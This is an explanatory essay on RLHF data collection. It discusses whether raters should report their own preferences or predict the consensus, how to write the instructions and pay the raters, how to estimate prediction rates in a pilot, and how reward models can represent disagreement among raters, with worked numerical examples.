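Chen, Feng and Yu accept that their rule may fail for political opinions and other polarized preferences. They consider its assumptions reasonable for judging the quality of language model outputs, where they expect people to agree widely. Wide agreement is plausible for errors in code or arithmetic, but less so for the contested subjects that datasets such as PRISM and CoVal were built to cover.

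The Last.fm version suggests a possible remedy, which is to reward raters for agreeing with similar people. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) describes a similar method that groups raters into clusters when the population is mixed. Suppose 80% of vegetarians and 20% of meat-eaters prefer A, and a rater gains by matching someone from her own group and loses by matching someone from the other. A vegetarian who prefers A then expects to gain 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.20 by saying so, and a meat-eater who prefers B expects the same.

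But the developer has to know which groups matter for each question, and raters still face pressure to conform. A vegetarian who prefers B would expect to lose 1.20 by saying so, because she now earns more by answering as other vegetarians do.

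## Writing and piloting the instructions

Paying raters carefully removes one reason for them to predict other people's answers, but they still need to know whether to report their own judgment or the consensus they expect. The developer can say which in the instructions, then run a pilot to see how raters interpret the project's existing wording.

A useful model for the instructions comes from Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* They recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for Re3Culture, a dataset about cultural values. One question was whether to accept a classmate's exam notes if you might be unable to return the favor. Participants answered each question twice, each time ranking the values that mattered and writing a response. In one version, they reported what their community broadly recognizes or expects,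 "even when you personally disagree". In the other, they gave their own view and were told not to substitute "what you believe to be the mainstream position".

Katz's survey of fraternity members showed that what a community expects can differ from what its members privately think. A developer who wants raters to predict people's own answers should therefore ask them how many people would choose each response if asked for their own view.

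### Eight choices

The table lists eight choices for the instructions and the main basis for each.

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Say which kind of answer you want | Experiment on hateful posts: raters agreed closely when given a detailed rule, but not when given only a short definition |
| Name the reference group | Reasoning: a prediction can be right about a country's adults and wrong about the other raters |
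| Ask for own and predicted answers in separate, labeled questions | Common practice in studies that collect both, including Re3Culture, but these did not test it against a single question |
| Randomize the order of the two questions, or give each rater only one | Studies of false consensus, in which the order affected the size of the effect |
| Allow "no preference" | Survey research, mostly on political opinions |
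| Pay a flat fee for own answers and a bonus for accurate predictions | Calculations of what each answer would earn |
| Say that disagreement is not penalized | Indirect: people reported coin flips more honestly when told that honesty would earn a bonus |
| Test comprehension with an item where the two answers differ | Reasoning |

None of these experiments had people compare chatbot responses, so the list is a starting point for developers. Several of the choices also need more explanation.

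Re3Culture participants always gave the community's answer before their own, and CoVal's raters always ranked responses for themselves first, so neither dataset can be used to measure how much the order affected the results. Asking each rater only one of the two questions avoids the problem, but then the developer can't compare a rater's two answers.

The case for a "no preference" option comes from survey research on non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people who were asked the same political question months apart often gave answers that looked random. They also cite research showing that answers change a lot when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.

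Suppose 30 of 100 raters prefer response A, 20 prefer B, and 50 have no preference. With a "no preference" option, A gets 60% of the votes for either response. Without one, the 50 might choose at random, which gives A about 55% and halves the best-fitting gap between the reward scores, from 0.41 to 0.20. Or they might pick the response they think most people would like. If all 50 pick B for this reason, B wins 70 to 30.

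It also helps to offer "I can't judge" for raters who don't know enough about the subject. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend not penalizing raters who use such options and tracking how often they do, because frequent use can reveal unclear criteria. Tired raters may also use them to avoid reading, so the developer should check how long those answers took.

The developer can pay raters for accurate predictions without collecting the reference group's own answers on every item, as long as raters can't tell which predictions will count toward the bonus. If the bonus shrinks with the square of the error, raters maximize their expected pay by entering the percentage they expect on average.

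If the instructions promise not to penalize disagreement, no quality check can penalize it. Yao and colleagues used a check that penalized agreement instead. Participants failed if more than 80% of their responses were highly similar from the personal and community perspectives. This rule would catch people who copied one answer into both boxes, but also people with typical views, who could pass only by inventing differences. Some of the difference between the two perspectives in Re3Culture may therefore come from the rule. A fairer check would look for copied text or implausibly fast answers.

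The comprehension test should be about a fictional person, so the right answers don't depend on the rater's own opinions. Suppose Maya prefers tea to coffee but thinks only 30% of adults in her country do. Her own answer is tea, and her prediction is 30%. A rater who enters coffee as Maya's own answer has confused the two questions. If Maya had expected most people to prefer tea, the same rater would have entered tea and passed.

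Raters who get the test wrong should see an explanation and try again, but the developer should keep their first attempts, which show how many people misread the instructions. Passing shows only that a rater understands the difference between their own judgment and the consensus they expect. An experienced worker might understand this and still suspect that the client wants something other than the worker's own judgment.

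### A sample instruction sheet

The sheet below uses the first section's question about eating meat. Response A argues that eating meat is wrong, and response B argues that it isn't. The reference group is adults in the United States.

> Someone asked a chatbot whether it is wrong to eat meat. Please read both responses before you answer.
>
> [Full text of Response A and Response B]
>
> **Your own answer**
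>
> If you had asked this question, which response would you rather receive? Answer for yourself, even if you think most people, the researchers or the company would choose differently. Please don't apply guidelines from other projects.
>
> Response A / Response B / No preference / I can't judge
>
> **Your prediction**
>
> We are asking 300 randomly chosen adults in the United States which response they would rather receive. Of those who choose A or B, what percentage do you think will choose A? Give your best estimate, whatever you would choose yourself.
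>
> ____ %
>
> **How we pay you**
>
> You will receive $1 for completing this page. Your own answer can't change your pay or your chances of getting more work, and we don't compare it with an answer key. You can earn up to 50 cents more if your prediction is accurate.

Half the raters should see the prediction question first. The comprehension test comes before the sheet and uses the same labels as the sheet ("your own answer" and "your prediction").

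The sheet asks which response the rater would rather receive because "Which is better?" makes it unclear whether she should choose for herself or for everyone who uses the chatbot. Researchers who want raters to judge what is in the public interest could instead ask, "Which response do you think the chatbot should give to everyone who asks this question?" The instructions should still tell raters not to guess what most people would say.

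Developers may need to tell raters that their answers will train an AI. Knowing this can change people's choices, as it did in Treiman and colleagues' games, so everyone whose answers will be compared should get the same explanation.

### A pilot with three groups

A pilot can estimate how many raters already treat the project's usual question as a request for a prediction. The developer randomly assigns raters to three groups and shows every group the same pair of responses.

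| Group | Question | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Own | Which response would you rather receive? | 60% |
| Prediction | Which response would most adults in the United States choose? | 80% |
| Usual | The project's existing wording | 70% |

The shares are made up. The 80% means that 80% of raters expect A to win a majority, not that they expect 80% of adults to choose it. This group gives a single choice instead of a percentage because the usual question also asks for a single choice.

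Suppose a share f of the usual group answers with a prediction, and everyone else gives their own answer. Writing O, P and U for the shares that choose A in the own, prediction and usual groups:

U = (1 − f) × O + f × P

f = (U − O) / (P − O) = (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 50%

The estimate is that half of the usual group answered with a prediction. Its standard error, which measures the typical error from random sampling, is approximately

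√(V_U + (1 − f)² V_O + f² V_P) / (P − O)

Each V is the sampling variance of one group's share, s(1 − s)/n for a share s and n raters. With 400 raters per group, the standard error is √0.000775 / 0.20, or about 14 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 77%, so even a pilot with 1,200 people gives only a rough estimate. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 3,100 raters per group.

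The estimate becomes useless when the own and prediction groups give similar answers. If their shares were 60% and 64%, and the usual group's was 62%, the formula would again give 50%, but with a standard error of about 74 points. A one-point shift in the usual group's share would change the estimate by 25 points. If the own and prediction shares were equal, the formula would divide by zero, and we couldn't tell from this pair of responses whether anyone in the usual group was predicting.

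Using more pairs is usually cheaper than recruiting more raters. The developer can use a small preliminary sample to find pairs on which own and predicted answers differ, and record which response is more popular among the predictions. In the main pilot, the developer sums U − O for those responses across all the pairs and divides by the sum of P − O. With 20 pairs like the one in the example, the standard error would fall to about 3 points if each rater's answers were independent. The real improvement will be smaller, because a rater who predicts the consensus on one pair probably does so on others.

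The formula also makes assumptions that, if false, cause errors more data can't fix. One is that raters in the own and prediction groups do as they were asked. If a fifth of the own group actually made predictions, the formula would give an estimate of 50% when the true figure was 60%.

Another assumption is that people who predict when they see the usual wording are no different from people who don't. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A and expect it to win, 20% prefer B but expect A to win, and 20% prefer B and expect it to win. Only those who prefer B but expect A to win would choose differently depending on which question they were answering. If 70% of the group given the usual wording choose A, then half of these people followed their prediction. The other 80% of raters would click the same response either way, so we can't tell which question they answered, and the true share of predictors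 could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. Predicting changes the labels, though, only when a rater's two answers differ.

The most serious problem is that other kinds of answers can produce the same result. If nobody in the usual group made a prediction, but a quarter chose A because they thought the guidelines favored it or that it was best for the public, A would get 0.75 × 60 + 25 = 70%. Careless raters cause a different error, because random clicks move the usual group's share toward 50%, which in this example makes predictions look rarer than they are. An estimate well below 0% or above 100% suggests that some raters gave neither their own answer nor a prediction. If the developer suspects that raters are following guidelines, it could ask a fourth group which response fits the guidelines better.

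To keep the groups comparable, the developer should recruit all of them from the people who normally do the work and pay everyone the same flat fee. If only the prediction group could earn an accuracy bonus, the developer couldn't separate the effect of pay from the effect of wording. If the usual form has no "no preference" option, the other two forms shouldn't have one either. The comprehension test must come at the end, because the usual group would learn from the question about Maya's tea a distinction that isn't in the usual instructions.

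### What consistency checks can find

Consistency checks can identify raters whose answers carry little information. Ghafouri and colleagues describe four such checks: repeating an item later, rewording it without changing its meaning, reversing the order of the responses, and comparing a rater's answers to different items that involve the same value.

For routine projects, they suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats from each rater. Adding 500 repeats to a project with 10,000 labels would cost $250 at 50 cents each. But 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of a rater's consistency. A rater who repeats her choice 65% of the time on average has about a 12% chance of matching herself on ten or fewer of the 20, no better than flipping a coin. People in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their choices 59% to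 74% of the time, so 65% is not unusually low.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100, and found 44 cases in which a person had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, mostly about greetings and simple facts, and another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral response about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. These classifications are the researchers' interpretations, since nobody asked the raters why their scores had changed.

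It is harder to say how common such reversals are in PRISM. In the paper's main analysis, scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (19.9%). But only 65 of the 136 pairs had the same response as well as the same prompt, and people can have good reasons to give different responses different scores. In an appendix that counts a much larger set of pairs, the rate is about 55%. The 44 cases can't be used to estimate a rate either, because they were selected for having different scores.

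For the rewording test, the researchers used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. In three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and not every decision is obvious. This researcher paired a question about how a security researcher would find an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them" with one that asked for "detailed steps". Some raters could reasonably have found the second more harmful, although the average ratings were almost identical, at 48 and 49.

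The finding that filtering flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts also comes from PluriHarms, but is based on a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variation in each rater's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variation in random sets of that rater's ratings. They called raters with high ratios inconsistent. They then simulated panels of five raters, drawn from all raters, the more consistent half, or the less consistent half, and compared the majority verdicts.

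The 18.6% is difficult to reconstruct. An appendix reports that 17 prompts flipped when the panels came from the more consistent half of raters and 11 when they came from the less consistent half, but it doesn't explain how these counts produce the percentage. The counts total 28, which is 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If that is how the researchers calculated it, removing the less consistent raters flipped only about 11%. The more consistent half also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Keeping only the more consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by about half that much, although the paper describes the full 13.2 points as the shift caused by filtering.

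The measure is also questionable, because prompts on the same theme are not equally harmful. A rater who scores a mild privacy question at 20 and a serious one at 90 may be judging carefully, yet her ratings vary more than those of someone who scores every privacy question at 80. Filtering by this measure could favor people who apply a blanket rule. The flipped verdicts show that the choice of raters affects the labels, but they don't show that the filtered labels are closer to what people think.

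Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a rewording study with 15 people, using two pairs of equivalent prompts about harm. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, and the shift was statistically significant for one of the two pairs. Two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by at least 15 points. These results are hard to reconcile, because the average is unlikely to have shifted by 17.7 points if the other 13 people changed their ratings by less than 15. The researchers say they did not design the study as a controlled experiment.

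People in that study also scored chatbot responses under two alternative wordings, "How much do you like this answer?" and "How much do you prefer this response?" The paper reports shifts only for the prompts about harm. Results for the "like" and "prefer" wordings would not have shown whether raters were predicting the consensus, because both questions are about the rater's own view.

### Why a consistent rater may still be predicting

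A rater can pass every consistency check by making the same guess about other people each time, for instance that most prefer polite, balanced responses. Similarly, Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look reliable even if the developer meant something else.

Filtering by consistency could even make the problem worse. Suppose half of 100 raters give their own answers and half give predictions. If predictions are easier to repeat, 60% of the first group might pass a consistency check, compared with 90% of the second. The developer would keep 30 people who gave their own answers and 45 who gave predictions, so the predictors' share would rise from 50% to 60%. These pass rates are hypothetical, but a developer shouldn't assume that a more consistent dataset contains more of the raters' own views.

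For important datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria and make their decisions. The developer could listen for remarks about what "people" would like or what "they" want as raters talk through a few comparisons. These interviews can reveal that some raters are predicting what others want, but the sample is too small to estimate reliably how many do.

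### Asking for written reasons

The developer can get similar information from more people by asking raters to write a sentence or two on why they chose a response. "I wanted a straight answer" suggests that the rater reported her own judgment, "most people would find this preachy" that she predicted other people's, and "we're supposed to stay neutral" that she followed a rule. Many reasons, such as "it's clearer", could fit any of these.

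In the three-group pilot, two people who don't know which group a reason came from could mark the reasons that mention how others would react. Suppose these made up 5% of reasons in the own group, 65% in the prediction group and 35% in the usual group. The pilot's formula would then give (35 − 5) / (65 − 5) = 50%, which would support the estimate from the choices. If the usual group mostly cited guidelines instead, the developer should doubt that estimate.

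CoVal shows how much detail raters can provide. Hitzig and colleagues asked participants to rate six criteria for each prompt from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and let them write and rate their own. When the prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants wanted the response to cite real trials and present both sides, and did not want it to hint that poorer people are lazy.

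To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. When two responses had different scores on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. The criteria therefore reflect some of what people wanted, but they predict one person's choice poorly, partly because the scores average the views of people who disagree.

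CoVal's criteria also describe what a good response does without showing whose judgment a rater is reporting. A rater might want both sides of the argument because she likes to decide for herself, because she thinks most people do, or because she thinks a chatbot shouldn't influence public opinion. To find out which reason applies, the developer has to ask the rater why the criterion matters to her. Raters should write their reasons before they see any examples, since Hitzig and colleagues warn that criteria written in advance may influence what people say.

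Yao and colleagues studied reasons that people had given without being asked about particular criteria. They took 775 PRISM conversations about values or controversial subjects and had a language model, GPT-5.4, classify the explanations in participants' written feedback. Only 11.4% of the feedback attributed the preference to value alignment, meaning that the response agreed with the person's values or cultural perspective. Helpfulness appeared in 55.7%, factual accuracy in 29.5% and fluency in 17.4%. (One comment could mention several reasons.)

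People also didn't mention values steadily more often as the values in the two responses grew further apart. The share was 5.7% for the quarter of pairs with the most similar values, then 15.5%, 13.9%, and 10.4% for the quarter with the least similar. Yao and colleagues conclude that preferring one response to another is not a reliable sign of agreeing with its values.

The 11.4% measures what people wrote, which may not include everything that influenced them. Someone might call a response helpful because it supports their values, or leave out a reason that seems obvious or embarrassing. The classifier also had no category for what other people would like, so the study can't show how many participants were predicting what others would like. A developer who wants to use written reasons to measure this has to include such a category, and should check a sample of the model's classifications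 by hand.

Checking whether a rater's reason fits her choice gives only weak evidence that it was her real reason, because many different reasons can seem to support the same choice. In Re3Culture, a language model rated 95.3% of participants' responses as fitting the values they had ranked. When the researchers swapped each participant's top two values, the model still rated 84.5% as fitting.

Raters who have to give a reason might also choose differently, for instance by picking the response that is easier to defend. The developer can test this by telling a random fifth of raters at the start that they will have to give reasons, and comparing their choices with everyone else's.

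## Training on own answers, predictions or both

A developer who has collected each rater's own judgment and their prediction of the consensus must decide whether the training target for each pair of responses will use the judgments, the predictions or both. The choice matters most when raters misjudge what other people prefer or when the pool of raters is skewed.

### Four targets from 20 raters

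Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a wedding toast. Response A is warm and safe, and response B includes a crude joke. A quarter of the country's adults are under 35. Of these younger adults, 20% prefer A, compared with 80% of older adults, so 65% of all adults prefer A.

The developer asks 20 raters which toast they prefer and what percentage of adults would choose A. Raters under 35 predict 51% on average, and older raters predict 59%. The representative panel has 5 raters under 35 and 15 older ones, and the skewed panel reverses those numbers. The table shows the target share for A and the best-fitting gap between the reward scores.

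| Target | Representative panel | Skewed panel |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of own answers | 100% (no finite gap) | 0% (no finite gap) |
| Full split of own answers | 65% (A leads by 0.62) | 35% (B leads by 0.62) |
| Average predicted split | 57% (A leads by 0.28) | 53% (A leads by 0.12) |
| Halfway between the two splits | 61% (A leads by 0.45) | 44% (B leads by 0.24) |

The full split of own answers is exactly right with the representative panel but 30 points too low with the skewed one, where a majority vote makes the raters look unanimous for the wrong response. The predictions differ by only 4 points between panels because both age groups are estimating the same number.

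That stability helps only if the estimates are roughly right. If every rater's estimate were 20 points lower, the representative panel would predict 37% for A, and training on those predictions would favor B even though 13 of the 20 raters prefer A. The halfway target would still favor A, but only at 51%.

A developer who knows the raters' ages can also correct the skewed panel by weighting each age group's own answers by its share of the population, which recovers the 65%. But five people's answers then get three-quarters of the weight, so the typical sampling error is about 14 points, compared with about 11 points for 20 randomly chosen raters.

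The more biased the predictions are, the less weight they deserve. In the earlier model, which treats each person as having polled twenty friends, predictions from 20 raters are as accurate as the raters' own answers if the predictions share a bias of about 11 points. Equal weights are then reasonable. The students in Ross and colleagues' studies were off by 9 and 15 points. Combining answers and predictions makes sense only for estimating how many people prefer A. The surprisingly popular rule also uses both answers and predictions, but it is meant for questions with a correct answer.

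### Can a few raters predict the split?

Machine learning researchers call a single recorded answer a hard label and a set of percentages a soft label. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes getting soft labels either by tallying many raters' hard labels or by asking each rater for probabilities. The second method could save money if a few raters could estimate what many would say.

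Chung, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers*, tested both own answers and predictions with 1,960 Mechanical Turk workers and 40 photographs of ambiguous facial expressions. Workers classified each expression on a five-step scale from negative to positive. Some gave their own view, and others predicted the answers of 100 other workers. Within each group, some picked one label, some ticked several, some ranked the labels, and some divided 100 tokens among them. The researchers compared the results with the split among 50 other workers who had each picked one label as their own view.

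The most efficient method was to have workers tick every label they expected others to choose. Six workers using this method estimated the split better than ten who each picked one label for themselves, and they took 21.4% less time in total. Much of the gain came from ticking several labels, since eight workers were enough when they ticked every label they themselves considered possible. When total time was held equal, there was no significant difference between giving one's own view and predicting others'. Dividing tokens among labels, the method closest to predicting percentages, was no better than picking one label for the same total time, because workers put too many tokens on too few labels.

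The winning method wouldn't work for comparing two responses, because in almost any pair some people would prefer each response, so raters would tick both. Chung and colleagues limit their advice to items that are themselves ambiguous. They doubt that predictions would work well where personal bias causes the disagreement, as in judging whether a political speech is liberal or conservative.

In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022), 248 people classified small, blurry pictures into ten categories. They gave a probability for the most likely category, could do the same for a second, and marked the categories they considered impossible. Image classifiers trained on these answers from about 6 raters per picture performed about as well as classifiers trained on hard labels (a single category from each rater) from 51. But each rater took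 about 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a hard label, so six raters spent a total of about 192 seconds per picture, more than the roughly 92 seconds 51 raters needed for hard labels.

The instructions also asked participants to consider how 100 crowdworkers might respond. A rater who answered 70% could therefore be reporting her own doubt about the picture or her guess about the crowd. The difference hardly matters for a blurry photograph, but a rater can be certain that she prefers one toast to another and still think the public is evenly divided.

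*Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) notes that people often find it hard to assign accurate probabilities, so a developer may need several raters anyway. The evidence for tallying labels from many raters is stronger. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), models trained on such tallies for three image and text datasets were at least as accurate as models trained on hard labels. Their predictions also diverged 32% less, on average, from the raters' actual splits. None of these studies used predicted splits for pairs of chatbot responses.

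### What happens when disagreement is removed

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how the treatment of disagreement among raters affects a trained chatbot. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, who each rated five responses to prompts about gender. Among other things, participants rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that a response was toxic. The researchers made five versions of the toxicity data and used each to train seven language models. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1.

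| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response, rounded | −0.229 |
| Most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. The amount of data could explain part of the difference. Raters disagreed on 85% of responses, so requiring unanimity discarded most of the dataset, while keeping every rating gave the models about three ratings per response.

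Majority vote may have done much worse than averaging because it works badly with about three raters and five possible ratings. If three raters give three different ratings, the "majority" is a random choice among them, which would explain why majority vote did hardly better than using one rater. The amount of data can't explain the gap, since both methods produce one rating per response. Hiding how much raters disagreed probably doesn't explain it either, since averaging does that too and worked almost as well as keeping every rating.

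The study therefore gives good evidence that handling rater disagreement differently changes the trained model, but weaker evidence that preserving minority views made the models less toxic. A less toxic model also doesn't necessarily match what raters want. Participants rated single responses, so the effect on direct comparisons could differ.

The choice of raters had a smaller but measurable effect on the trained models. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher for models trained on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'.

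### Reward models that represent disagreement

A standard reward model gives each response a single score, even when it is trained on the full split of raters' own answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways the model's input doesn't record, and they compare every pair equally often, the model ranks responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

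Three possible responses to the question about eating meat are A (it is wrong), B (it is fine) and D (no moral discussion). Suppose 60% of raters are meat-eaters who rank them B, A, D from best to worst, and 40% are vegetarians who rank them A, D, B. A wins 40% of votes against B and 100% against D, an average of 70%. B wins 60% against each. The reward model therefore scores A highest, even though most raters prefer B to A.

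If all the raters instead picked the response they expected most people to prefer, and guessed correctly, B would win all its comparisons. Whether A or B should win is debatable, but the predictions wouldn't show that 40% of raters rank B last.

Neither kind of label shows how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather read about things other than Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money. Training it on accurate predictions of what most users prefer would lead to the same result.

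Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response. They tested it on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model detected the conflict without information about which labels came from which task. A dataset that mixes raters' own answers with their predictions has the same defect, because it doesn't record which question each rater was answering. A developer could infer from a wide range of scores that something is inconsistent, but not what caused it.

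Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested a later version on two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of chatbot responses. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers tested whether a reward model could distinguish pairs that strongly divided raters from pairs on which they agreed. Standard reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, even when trained on every individual label. Keeping every rater's label in the training data is therefore not enough if the model cannot represent the disagreement.

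The new model predicts an average score and a variance for each response, and learns from ties and from how strongly raters preferred one response. It scored 0.62 and 0.58 on the two datasets and picked the preferred response as often as standard models did. Models trained with Siththaranjan and colleagues' method scored 0.55 and 0.57, but picked the preferred response only 53% and 57% of the time.

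If the labels are predictions, these models learn how much raters' beliefs about other people vary, which can differ greatly from how much their values vary. For example, if the public is divided but every rater correctly predicts the majority's choice, the labels are unanimous and the model fails to capture the division. If every rater prefers A but half of them wrongly think most people prefer B, the labels split evenly and the model infers a conflict of values that doesn't exist.

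Another approach is to train several reward models. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, require the share of reward models that score one response above another to match the share of raters who prefer it. For the toast, 13 of 20 equally weighted reward models would score A higher. The developer can then train a chatbot on each reward model and show users several answers, let them choose a chatbot, or pick one at random.

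Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of reward models can come close to matching all the shares. They also note that many different populations can produce the same shares. If half of raters prefer the crude toast and half prefer a blunt work email, the percentages don't show whether these are the same people. The percentages also don't show whether raters gave their own answers or predicted other people's, so a set of models trained on predicted splits would represent the public as raters imagine it.

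### Inferring a shared answer without predictions

A developer who wants to know a community's standard may not need to ask anyone to predict it. Cultural consensus theory, which the anthropologists Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder published in 1986, infers shared answers from the pattern of agreement among people's own answers. The blog post *Large language model alignment "bias" and cultural consensus theory* suggests applying the theory to ChatGPT and relates it to a 1979 model by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, which estimates each rater's accuracy and the true answers together, without an answer key.

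In the simplest version, rater i knows the shared answer to a fraction D_i of the questions and guesses the rest. With two options per question, the chance that raters i and j match is

D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j) / 2

Doubling the match rate and subtracting 1 therefore gives D_i D_j. Suppose raters 1 and 2 match on 74% of questions, raters 1 and 3 on 70%, and raters 2 and 3 on 65%. The products are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, which fit only if raters 1, 2 and 3 know 80%, 60% and 50% of the answers. The method then gives more weight to raters who know more. If rater 1 says A and the other two say B, there is about a 57% chance that the shared answer is B.

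All this assumes that a shared answer exists. The usual test applies factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns, to the corrected agreement rates of all pairs of raters. If all raters draw on the same set of answers, one pattern should explain most of the agreement. By convention, it should explain at least three times as much as the next one, and no rater should have a negative value of D. Two groups of raters who gave opposite answers to every question could meet the first condition, but one group would have negative values of D.

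The test needs many questions on one subject, such as politeness at work, so it can't settle a single comparison. It also can't distinguish raters' own answers from their predictions, since raters who all predict the same majority view would pass easily. Because the method treats dissent as a lack of knowledge, it suits questions about local customs better than moral disputes.

### When predictions are the right target

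Predictions are the right training target when a good response depends on what people expect of each other. Suppose everyone at an office wears a suit only because they think their colleagues expect it. A new employee who asks what to wear on the first day needs to know about that expectation, even if nobody likes suits. If she asks whether her colleagues would mind a more relaxed dress code, the response should be based on their own answers.

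Many of a model's defaults, such as how formal to be with a stranger or whether a joke suits a company newsletter, are meant to match community standards. If the aim is to avoid offending people, the standard is what actually offends them, and raters' predictions are only an easy way to estimate it. Predictions are acceptable for low-stakes defaults if a sample of the community's own answers shows they are accurate enough.

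Predictions are the wrong target when a developer is deciding which moral or political views a chatbot should express, or has promised the public a say in how it behaves. Most of the fraternity members in Katz's survey privately didn't support excluding minorities, but a chatbot trained on their predictions would have defended it. Users might then have taken its answers as further evidence that most people wanted exclusion, and later raters might have predicted this more confidently. Nobody appears to have measured such a feedback loop in chatbots, but it would be hard to detect if developers collected only predictions, because they couldn't compare them with the raters' own answers.
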